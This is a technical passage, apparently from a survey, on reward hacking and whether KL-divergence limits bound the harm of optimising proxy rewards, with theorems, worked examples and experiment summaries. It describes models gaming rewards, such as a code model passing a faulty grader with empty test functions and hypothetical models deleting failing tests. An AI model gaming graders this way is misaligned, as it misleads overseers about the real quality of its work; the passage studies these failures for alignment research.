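Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) consider a different path, steepest ascent, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. The visit counts of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The path starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest. The true reward also rises on this first stretch if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero, it must turn to follow that face. The proxy reward still rises after the turn, but the true reward may fall.

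In the three-answer example, the path first moves probability from the third answer to the first, until the policy is (0.7, 0.3, 0). It then moves probability from the second answer to the first. The original true reward rises from 0.60 to 0.70 in the first stage and to 1 in the second. The alternative true reward in the table rises from 0.55 to 0.65, then falls to 0.50.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for a designer who knows an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards. The rule stops training when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance in visit counts falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy arrow. (Their printed pseudocode reverses this inequality.) With θ = 60 degrees, the threshold in the example is 0.61. The proxy gains 0.71 per unit before the turn and 0.35 after it, so the rule stops training at the turn. This avoids the fall in the second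 case but gives up 0.30 of true reward in the first.

They tested the rule in small environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems, with random pairs of rewards at various angles. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented this every time, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

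The 19.3% figure depends on the rewards and environments sampled, so it is weak evidence of how often language models would show such a fall. Karwowski and colleagues also computed the best policy at each strength of regularisation instead of training a neural network step by step. One of their two methods rewards randomness in the policy, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniformly random base policy. These experiments support the claim that most pairs of rewards cause no fall along an idealised path, but they do not establish that real training follows such a path.

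### Where real training goes

The best-known measurements of true reward during language-model training come from Gao and colleagues. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its comparisons. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

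- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data up to about 6 nats and used it to predict the true reward up to about 10 nats, and the prediction held. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

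These results partly support both sides. The curves are smooth enough to predict, which is evidence against the view that nobody can assume anything about the path an optimiser takes. But they also show that policies on the same training path can form hacking pairs.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward. A policy on the tilted path has the highest proxy reward possible for its divergence, so these runs cannot have been on the path. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which suggests that the penalty brought the runs closer to the path. The penalty did not measurably improve the true reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. It affected the true reward much as stopping early did.

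Experiments by Li and colleagues show more directly what can happen off the path. Their checker never rejects a correct answer, so accuracy on the tilted path could not have fallen below the base model's 0.44. But when all 64 multiplication problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, plain gradient descent drove accuracy to zero.

This happens because the problems share weights. A training step that makes a wrong answer more likely on one problem also tends to make it more likely on others. Training therefore raises the answer's probability across all problems when it is done on a problem where the answer is accepted, and lowers it when the answer is rejected. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training with the Adam optimiser cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 0.13 to 0.025, well below what the tilted path predicts. When each problem had its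 own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

When each problem had its own wrong answer, a strong KL penalty (β = 0.3) brought training back to the path. The wrong share returned to its base level, but accuracy was 0.82 instead of 0.98. Li and colleagues used a model with about 100,000 parameters and planted the wrong answers in its earlier training, so the effect sizes may not carry over to large models.

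Gradient training can leave the path even with a single prompt. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.1, an accepted wrong answer has 0.5, and 40 rejected answers have 0.01 each. With a step size of 1, each answer's logit changes by its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward. The wrong answer's logit rises by 0.2 and the right answer's by 0.04. The acceptance rate rises from 0.60 to 0.64, but accuracy falls from 0.100 to 0.094. On the tilted path, accuracy would have risen towards 0.167.

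Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning does not move arbitrarily far from the base policy. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning on the model's own answers tends to reach policies with a low KL divergence from the base, among the many that solve a new task. With an accept-or-reject checker, the policy closest to the base that always passes is the base policy restricted to accepted answers, which is where the tilted path ends. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting to its use of the model's own answers, not to the KL penalty. A run without a penalty may therefore stay fairly close to the path. But a tendency towards low divergence does not ensure that the mix of right and wrong accepted answers stays fixed, and in Li and colleagues' experiments the mix changed.

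Some training methods follow the path but go further along it than one would expect from the penalty. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) analyses training for image generators in which the policy from each round becomes the base policy for the next. The values of λ then add up, so ten rounds at λ = 1 lead to the same policy as one round at λ = 10. In the three-answer example, no single round moves the policy by more than 0.063 nats, but after ten rounds it is 0.67 nats from the original base. This would be good under the original true reward, but the different true reward would end up at 0.50, below its starting value.

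### Why Skalse and colleagues compare all pairs

Skalse and colleagues considered restricting their definition to sequences of policies along which the proxy reward keeps rising. They point out that the restriction would change nothing, because any two policies with different proxy rewards form such a sequence. A narrower definition would need an assumption about which sequences an optimiser can follow.

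This assumption could fail, because an optimiser that has settled on a mediocre policy may later find a very different one with a much higher proxy reward. In one case they cite, better optimisation led a simulated running robot to a cartwheeling motion that outperformed its earlier behaviour by so much that it broke the simulator. A proxy that was safe on the earlier path might not be safe after such a jump, unless it is unhackable on the full policy set and therefore safe on any path.

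The experiments on shared weights strengthen this reply, because changing only the learning rate or the optimiser can reverse the effect on accuracy. Yet a checker with one harmless flaw fails the strict definition, just as a checker that ruins the model does. To tell them apart, a developer has to examine the likely training runs.

### Checking a path before training

A developer can estimate the true reward along the tilted path without training a policy, by sampling answers from the base policy, scoring them with both rewards, and reweighting them by exp(λ · R₁). Aouad and colleagues did this with 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward along each proxy's path.

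This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory suggests that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm itself, so doubling the comparisons would justify raising the limit by about 0.7 nats, and the experiment's 500-fold increase would justify raising it by about 6.2 nats. A limit that stops training near the peak for one reward model may therefore be too loose for another trained on less data.

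The estimate covers only answers that appear in the sample. Reweighting 8,192 answers cannot represent a policy more than about 9 nats from the base, and the estimates become unreliable well before that, once a few answers have most of the weight. A worthless answer that the base policy gives once in a million attempts will probably not be in the sample. If the proxy overrates that answer enough, policies far enough along the true tilted path will give it often, and the estimate will miss this.

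## The argument that a KL ball caps the harm

Under the strict definition, a hack that lowers true reward by 0.0001 counts the same as one that eliminates it. One can therefore accept that every KL ball contains hacking pairs and still defend the KL limit by arguing that a policy close to the base policy cannot lose much true reward. Even *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which gives a second proof of the impossibility theorem, says that small and rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. On this view, the right test is how far true reward can fall below the base policy's.

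### Pinsker's inequality

If the true reward always lies in an interval of width M, every policy π satisfies

|J₂(π) − J₂(π₀)| ≤ M · √(KL(π ‖ π₀) / 2).

The total variation distance between two policies is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Moving a share t changes the expected reward by at most M · t, a limit reached when the whole share moves between the best answer and the worst. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds t by √(KL/2).

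| KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible loss, as a share of the reward range |
|---|---|
| 0.0017 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 |

The first row is the hack from the three-answer example, where the actual loss was 0.01. At 2 nats the bound equals the whole range, so it rules out no possible loss. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality replaces the square root in this bound with √(1 − exp(−KL)), which never reaches 1 but is already 0.93 at 2 nats and 0.99998 at 10.

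The bound can be almost exact for small balls. If the base policy is right half the time, a ball of 0.1 nats contains a policy that is right 28% of the time, a loss of 22 percentage points. The bound is looser for a better base policy. If the base policy is right 99% of the time, every policy in a ball of the same size is right at least about 92% of the time.

Language-model training usually goes well past the point where the bound is useful. Gao and colleagues measured runs at around 10 nats. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the range, the divergence must stay below 0.02 nats, or 0.0001 nats per token for a 200-token answer. A limit on the average divergence over prompts also allows much larger divergences on individual prompts. For example, an average limit of 0.01 nats allows 1 nat on one prompt in a hundred, and on that prompt the bound is 0.71 of the range.

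Wahi applies the same inequality to the gap between the proxy and the true reward. If the proxy's errors on individual answers lie in an interval of width E, the expected gap can grow by at most E · √(KL/2). Subtracting this from the proxy's gain gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward:

J₂(π) − J₂(π₀) ≥ J₁(π) − J₁(π₀) − E · √(KL(π ‖ π₀) / 2).

At λ = 1 on the tilted path of the three-answer example, the proxy has gained 0.13 and the last term is 0.18, since E is 1, so the true reward can have fallen by at most 0.05. It actually rose by 0.11, which illustrates Wahi's warning that the bound can be loose. Wahi also stresses that the developer has to control the divergence between outputs, not just the number of edits to a prompt, because one edited instruction can change a model's answers completely.

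### Hacking with a tolerance

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a version of exploitation that ignores small reversals. It concerns learned models of an environment, but the definition carries over directly to rewards. Call two rewards τ-hackable on a policy set if it contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π′) − J₁(π) > τ and J₂(π) − J₂(π′) > τ.

Otherwise they are τ-unhackable. Setting τ to zero gives back the strict definition.

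A small enough KL ball makes every pair of rewards τ-unhackable. Each policy in a ball of D nats is within a total variation distance of √(D/2) from the base policy, so any two are at most √(2D) apart. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, J can't differ between two policies in the ball by more than this. A radius of τ²/2 nats is therefore enough. This is 0.02 nats for a tolerance of 0.2, and 0.00125 nats for a tolerance of 0.05.

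This holds however bad the proxy is. Suppose the proxy is one minus the true reward, so it ranks every pair of answers backwards. In a ball of 0.00125 nats it is still 0.05-unhackable, even though optimising it lowers the true reward as far as possible within the ball. In a ball this small, τ-unhackability depends only on the radius, whereas strict unhackability is a demanding condition on the proxy.

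A more accurate proxy allows a larger ball if we use the width E of the proxy's errors in the bound. A reversal of more than τ on both rewards changes the gap between the rewards by more than 2τ, and the gap can change by at most E · √(2D) within the ball. A radius of 2τ²/E² nats therefore rules out such reversals. With a tolerance of 0.05 and an error width of 0.2, this radius is 0.125 nats, a hundred times the radius that works for every proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar trade-off for planning, where a more accurate model of the environment allows an agent to plan further ahead. With an effective horizon of 10 steps, the paper's simplest bound on the size of a reversal is 100 times the model's largest error in transition probabilities.

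If both differences must exceed τ, then at τ = 0.05 a policy that gains 0.01 of proxy reward and loses 0.5 of true reward would not count as a hack, although an optimiser might well move to it. The threshold that Skalse and colleagues suggested applies only to the fall in true reward, so it would count this policy as a hack. In the example with errors spanning 0.2, using that threshold reduces the guaranteed safe radius from 0.125 to 0.031 nats.

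### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use the base policy to define both reasonable proxies and hacking. They consider strict unhackability "clearly too restrictive" because only rescaled copies of the true reward satisfy it. They also want to exclude cases where the reward was never a sensible proxy. Optimising the negative of the true reward does harm, for example, but it would be odd to call this hacking a proxy.

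In their definition, a proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if at least one of its optimal policies earns less true reward in this way.

One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars share a highway with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed, which correlates with short commutes when everyone drives normally. The trained cars stop on the on-ramp and block the cars behind them. Traffic on the highway speeds up because nobody merges, while the cars on the ramp never arrive.

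In the three-answer example, the best policy for the proxy always gives the first answer. It earns a true reward of 1 and the base policy earns 0.60, so the proxy is not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. With the alternative true reward from the tilted-path table, the same policy earns 0.50 and the base policy earns 0.55, so the proxy is hackable. Under the strict definition, both pairs of proxy and true reward are hackable in every KL ball.

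### Their lower bound on true reward

The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues covers any policy π that avoids everything the base policy never does:

(J₂(π) − J₂(π₀)) / σ₂ ≥ (1/r) · [ (J₁(π) − J₁(π₀)) / σ₁ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. The left side is the gain in true reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The first term in the square brackets is the gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations. The second term is a penalty that grows with the chi-squared divergence χ² between the occupancy measures of π and π₀. Its factor √(1 − r²) reflects the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. The penalty disappears when the correlation r is 1, and the factor is 0.76 when r is 0.65.

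To prove this, we shift and scale both rewards to have mean zero and variance one under the base policy. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average can change by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) between the base policy and π. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward, and rearranging gives the theorem.

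A worse proxy gives a weaker guarantee despite the factor 1/r, because no policy can raise the proxy by more than √χ² standard deviations. The guaranteed gain is therefore at most √χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r standard deviations. This is 0.63√χ² for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.16√χ² for a correlation of 0.31.

In the three-answer example, the proxy reward has a correlation of 0.65 with the original true reward and 0.31 with the alternative. The theorem gives these results along the tilted path.

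| λ | χ² | Guaranteed gain, original true reward | Actual gain | Guaranteed gain, alternative true reward | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.053 | 0.110 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.093 | 0.275 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.090 | 0.396 | −0.058 | −0.048 |

At λ = 1, the theorem guarantees an improvement under either true reward, whereas the bound from the error range only rules out a fall of more than 0.05. Under the alternative true reward, the guarantee and the actual gain both end at λ = 3.

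The guarantee covers only comparisons with the base policy. As λ increases from 1 to 2, the alternative true reward falls from 0.572 to 0.565 while the proxy reward rises. This is a hack by the strict definition, but not by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because both policies still score above the base policy's 0.55.

A designer who knew r could maximise the right side of the inequality. The base policy scores zero there, so the policy that maximises it scores at least zero and cannot earn less true reward than the base policy. In practice the designer has to estimate r from answers whose true reward people have judged. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the base policy is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, r is at least 0.9.

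This guarantee also requires a larger rise in the proxy as the policy moves away from the base. Since KL is at most ln(1 + χ²), a divergence of 10 nats implies a χ² of at least 22,025. At that divergence, with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy would have to rise by about 65 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement in the true reward. If it rises by two standard deviations, the theorem can guarantee an improvement only within about 3.1 nats of the base.

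Even close to the base policy, the theorem may fail to confirm a real improvement. For every correlation r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves both rewards but the lower bound never rises above zero. In these cases, only one prompt gives the policy a real choice, between two answers, and the same answer scores higher on both rewards. The correlation is below 1 only because the rewards also differ on things the policy cannot change. Subtracting each prompt's average reward under the base policy is an easy fix. It removes those differences without changing any policy's gain, so the correlation becomes 1.

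### Why chi-squared divergence and occupancy measures

KL and chi-squared divergence give very different weight to answers that are rare under the base policy. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀ over the new policy's answers, while chi-squared averages the ratio minus one. An answer that has become 1,000 times more likely counts as 6.9 in KL and 999 in chi-squared. The correlation r only limits the proxy's average squared error under the base policy, so the proxy can be badly wrong about rare answers. Moving much probability to those answers sharply increases chi-squared divergence, but a KL limit may not cap the harm if the errors have heavy tails.

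The theorem uses occupancy measures because small changes in each action can add up to a large change in the states an agent reaches. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy reward penalizes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

In a simpler case, an agent starts in a good state, and at each of 100 steps the base policy has a 1% chance of moving permanently to a bad state. A new policy that doubles this chance to 2% raises the share of time spent in the bad state from 37% to 57%, although the KL divergence between the action distributions averages only 0.0017 nats per step. With 1,000 steps and chances of 0.1% and 0.2%, the shares barely change, but the average divergence falls to 0.00017 nats per step.

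Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that penalising the average divergence between action distributions cannot guarantee an improvement. For any penalty scale and any standard divergence, there is an environment in which some policy raises the penalised objective and lowers the true reward.

The result depends on averaging over steps. In the simpler case, the total divergence over the episode is about 0.17 nats for both lengths. If the environment responds to actions in the same way under both policies, this total is the KL divergence between their distributions over whole episodes. Pinsker's inequality then limits the shift in the share of time spent in the bad state to 29 percentage points, and the actual shift is 20. A developer can therefore keep the cap by limiting the total divergence, but must allow less divergence per step as episodes get longer.

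For single-turn answers, the divergence between two policies' occupancy measures equals the divergence between their answer distributions, averaged over prompts. The occupancy measure of a prompt and answer is the frequency of the prompt times the probability of the answer, and both policies face the same prompts, so the frequencies cancel when we compare them. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for KL, chi-squared and other divergences of the same family. They also prove that the two kinds of KL divergence are equal when each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given prefix. Neither proof covers conversations over several turns or agents that use tools, since users and tools also affect the next state.

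### What happened in the experiments

To test this on a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues started from a fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight they tried, along with results from two of their simulations.

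| | Language model | Insulin treatment (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| KL, actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −1.29 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy measures | same as for actions | −47.6 | −1.15 |

Either penalty kept the language model from collapsing. The improvements over the base policy were small, at 0.44 for KL and 0.57 for chi-squared, and they differed by less than the standard deviation across the KL runs, which was 0.27. The evidence that chi-squared is more reliable is somewhat stronger. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the base model's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs had a median of 51.5%, but one won only 12%.

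Choosing the best penalty weight requires the true reward, which a developer does not have. Two of the nine KL weights tested improved on the base policy, as did five of the nine chi-squared weights. With the weakest KL penalties, the true reward fell to about 9, as it did with no penalty. A KL penalty therefore prevented hacking only when it was strong enough, and the experiment does not show how to find that strength from the proxy alone.

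In the insulin simulation, the penalties on actions did not improve on the base policy at any weight, while the chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures recovered most of what training on the true reward achieved (−43.4). This supports the theory's prediction that the two kinds of penalty differ in tasks with many steps.

### A guarantee for two policies

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also aims to keep true reward from falling below that of a reference policy, but it changes the proxy instead of limiting the policy. It guarantees that the final policy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy, with one corollary for Skalse and colleagues' definition and another for Laidlaw and colleagues'. On a set containing only the final and reference policies, both definitions require the same thing, because the proxy already ranks its own optimal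 policy at least as high as the reference.

The proof relies on regret, which measures how much worse the choices in an episode are than optimal ones. Under the repaired proxy, episodes of its optimal policy have zero regret, the lowest possible value. If people preferred some episode of the reference policy to one of these, a proxy matching that preference would have to assign the reference episode negative regret, which is impossible. Every episode of the optimal policy is therefore at least as good as every episode of the reference policy.

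This argument requires people to compare every pair of episodes and judge them by regret without errors. The paper calls the regret assumption strong for its own experiments, which used noisy simulated preferences based on total reward. The corollaries also do not cover any other policy near the reference, so they do not show that a proxy is unhackable on a KL ball.

The experiments show that any cap measured from a base policy guarantees little when that policy is poor. Repairing the proxy worked better than optimising the original proxy with the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues, and it still matched or beat all the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

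### A ball too small to learn in

Pinsker's inequality limits gains as well as losses. Suppose the base policy has a 76% chance of answering each problem correctly. Raising this to 91% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.076 nats, and a ball of that size also contains policies that are right only 58% of the time. Shrinking the ball to exclude those policies also rules out the improvement to 91%.

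Tightening the limit can improve performance, up to a point. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that increasing the KL penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but raised the trained model's win rate. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiments, the true reward peaked at a KL weight of 0.025. At the two strongest weights, it was 16.33 and 16.25, slightly below the base policy's.

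In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a case where a KL penalty stopped hacking but also stopped most of the learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems with a faulty grader. A solution earned full marks if it passed the real tests, or if the model supplied its own test function, even an empty one, that ran without an error. They counted a response as a hack if it used this loophole and its solution was wrong.

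| | Accuracy, training prompt (%) | Accuracy, no system prompt (%) | Hacking, training prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 38.0 | 43.3 | 0.0 |
| No KL penalty | 45.4 ± 6.3 | 43.3 ± 2.4 | 49.8 ± 7.8 |
| KL penalty on the policy | 40.7 ± 1.8 | 42.0 ± 2.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| KL penalty under another prompt | 44.2 ± 3.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |

Zhao and colleagues found that the usual KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05, cut hacking from 49.8% to zero. But accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's under all four system prompts they tested, and they conclude that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful change.

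The effect on hacking is much clearer than the effect on learning. Under the training prompt, the penalty lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, which is less than the 6.3-point spread between runs without it. With no system prompt, training without a penalty did not raise accuracy, so the penalty had no gain to reduce. Zhao and colleagues give results for only one weight of this penalty, and a smaller weight might have stopped the hacking and kept more of the gain.

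Their own method suggests the trade-off depends on where the penalty applies. They trained the model under a prompt that describes it as an expert programmer, but measured KL divergence on its answers without a system prompt. Hacking almost disappeared, and accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, close to the result without a penalty. Across penalty weights from 0.01 to 1, hacking stayed at or below 0.7% under the four prompts, and larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

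The penalty puts no direct limit on how far the model's answers move under the training prompt, so Pinsker's inequality does not explain this success. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the loophole during training, so there were fewer successful attempts to reinforce. If so, the method depends on the hack being rare at first and on the change carrying over from one prompt to another. They tested this for a single loophole in one small model.

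## The argument that a KL ball leaves room for serious hacking

Pinsker's inequality caps the loss of true reward only when the KL divergence is below 2 nats, and language-model training can reach 10. Critics of KL limits argue that a ball large enough for useful training contains policies that do serious harm, so it fails even the weaker test of keeping the true reward near the base policy's. Most of their arguments concern behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Making such behaviour common takes little KL divergence, because the amount needed depends on the logarithm of the behaviour's probability under the base policy.

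### How common a rare behaviour can become

Suppose a coding model deletes failing tests in one answer in a million. Sort all answers into those with this behaviour and those without it. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that merging outcomes in this way never increases the KL divergence between two policies. So if the behaviour has probability q under the base policy and p under the new one,

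p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀).

With q at one in a million and p at 0.76, the first term is 0.76 · ln(760,000), or 10.29, and the second is 0.24 · ln(0.24), or −0.34. The sum is 9.95 nats. At p = 0.77 it is 10.10, so a limit of 10 nats allows the behaviour in about 76% of answers. A policy can reach this frequency by scaling the pretrained model's probabilities, with one factor for all answers that show the behaviour and another for all other answers.

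| Base probability | Limit of 0.1 nats | Limit of 1 nat | Limit of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |
| One in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% |

Making the behaviour a million times rarer in the base policy only halves the highest frequency it can reach in the 10-nat ball. So safety training that makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it gives little protection against later optimisation within such a ball. The chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues use, is about 580,000 for the policy at 76%.

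### A reward model that is almost never wrong

Optimisation favours such a policy if the proxy overrates the rare behaviour, and the rewards need not be extreme. Suppose ordinary answers score 0.25 on both rewards, while one worthless answer, with a base probability of one in a million, has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1. The proxy's average error on the base policy's answers is one millionth of a point. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the worthless answer by exp(0.75/0.05), or about 3.3 million. It gives that answer 77% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.06. The KL divergence is about 10 nats.

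*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low expected error on the training data guarantees low regret. Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible. But for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions on which a reward model can be that accurate and still lead to a policy with high regret. The paper shows that similar problems persist when training includes a penalty for leaving the base policy.

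With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy can be up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as the base policy to give a particular answer. To be sure that the average error stays below 0.01 after training, a developer would need it to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ under the base policy, which nobody could confirm by checking sampled answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise derives a shortfall in true reward that grows as the proxy's errors grow and the KL penalty weakens.

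### Heavy-tailed rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* considers proxy rewards with no upper limit. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base.

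The construction raises the probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and keeps the relative probabilities of answers within each side of the threshold unchanged. The answers above t then contribute at least c to the expected proxy reward. The new policy's KL divergence from the base model is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/F(t)), where F(t) is the base model's probability of a score above t. For a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

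The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where F(t) is 1/t³, with a light tail, where F(t) is e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 10.0 |

Every policy in the table gains at least about 10 points of proxy reward. With the heavy tail, an optimiser can keep this gain while making the KL divergence arbitrarily small, whereas with the light tail the divergence approaches 10 nats.

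If the true reward is light-tailed, it approaches the base policy's level as the KL divergence goes to zero. The theorem therefore describes a huge proxy gain with no real improvement, which is less serious than a large fall in true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also gives a less formal argument for the case where a developer holds the KL divergence at a fixed positive value. In this argument, a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks and how extreme its hacks are. More extreme hacks use more of the allowed KL divergence, which the policy can offset by hacking less often or lowering quality. Once hacks supply most of the proxy reward, lowering quality loses less of that reward, so quality is likely to fall back towards the base policy's level.

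A real language model has finitely many answers, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The paper notes this in a footnote and treats heavy tails as an approximation, useful when the scores become large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well. The approximation matters in the table, where a KL divergence of 0.02 nats requires scores above 10,000, although the average score under the base policy is 1.5.

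### Measurements of reward tails

The 2024 experiments in *Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. The Pythia model's scores on random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat. The distribution of Starling's scores on 30,000 random token sequences was ambiguous.

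Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the experiments also included a search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one found was so unlikely under Llama that a policy using it in 1% of answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This is evidence against extreme hacks at low KL divergence in that model, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

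Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tails of scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer family of reward models, closely match a truncated normal distribution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. (The word "heavy" has another meaning in Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, who apply it to bounded rewards when many answers score near the maximum.)

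Tail measurements can mislead. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied toxicity scores for the outputs of four language models. The scores seemed heavy-tailed, but they looked light-tailed after Zhou applied a transformation that removed their upper limit of 1. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model seemed to make its tail much heavier, but the difference almost vanished with 30,000 prompts. Zhou notes that the 2024 tests of reward models did not check whether their estimates stayed stable as the threshold changed.

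### Light tails are not enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also has a reassuring theorem. If the proxy is the sum of the true reward and an error, both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The theorem is false unless the error is also assumed to be independent of the true reward, a condition that the paper gives elsewhere but omits from the printed theorem. For example, if the error is always minus twice the true reward, the proxy is the negative of the true reward, and optimising it drives the true reward down without limit.

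Errors that average zero at every level of true reward can also cause trouble. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is normally distributed, and the proxy makes random errors only on answers whose true reward lies between −1 and 1. Extremely high proxy scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre answers, because a large error is much more likely than an equally large true reward. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores never raises the average true reward above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, since an answer with a true reward near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach a given score.)

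*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real scores. Six reward models scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem and language model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Wrong answers can then make up most of the very highest scorers, even if both groups' scores are normally distributed.

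Here is an example of what this can do inside a KL ball. Suppose half the base policy's answers are correct. Proxy scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. Accuracy changes along the tilted path as follows.

| λ | KL (nats) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.6 | 1.8 | 83% |
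| 3.2 | 8.3 | 50% |
| 3.38 | 10.0 | 41% |
| 4 | 17 | 12% |

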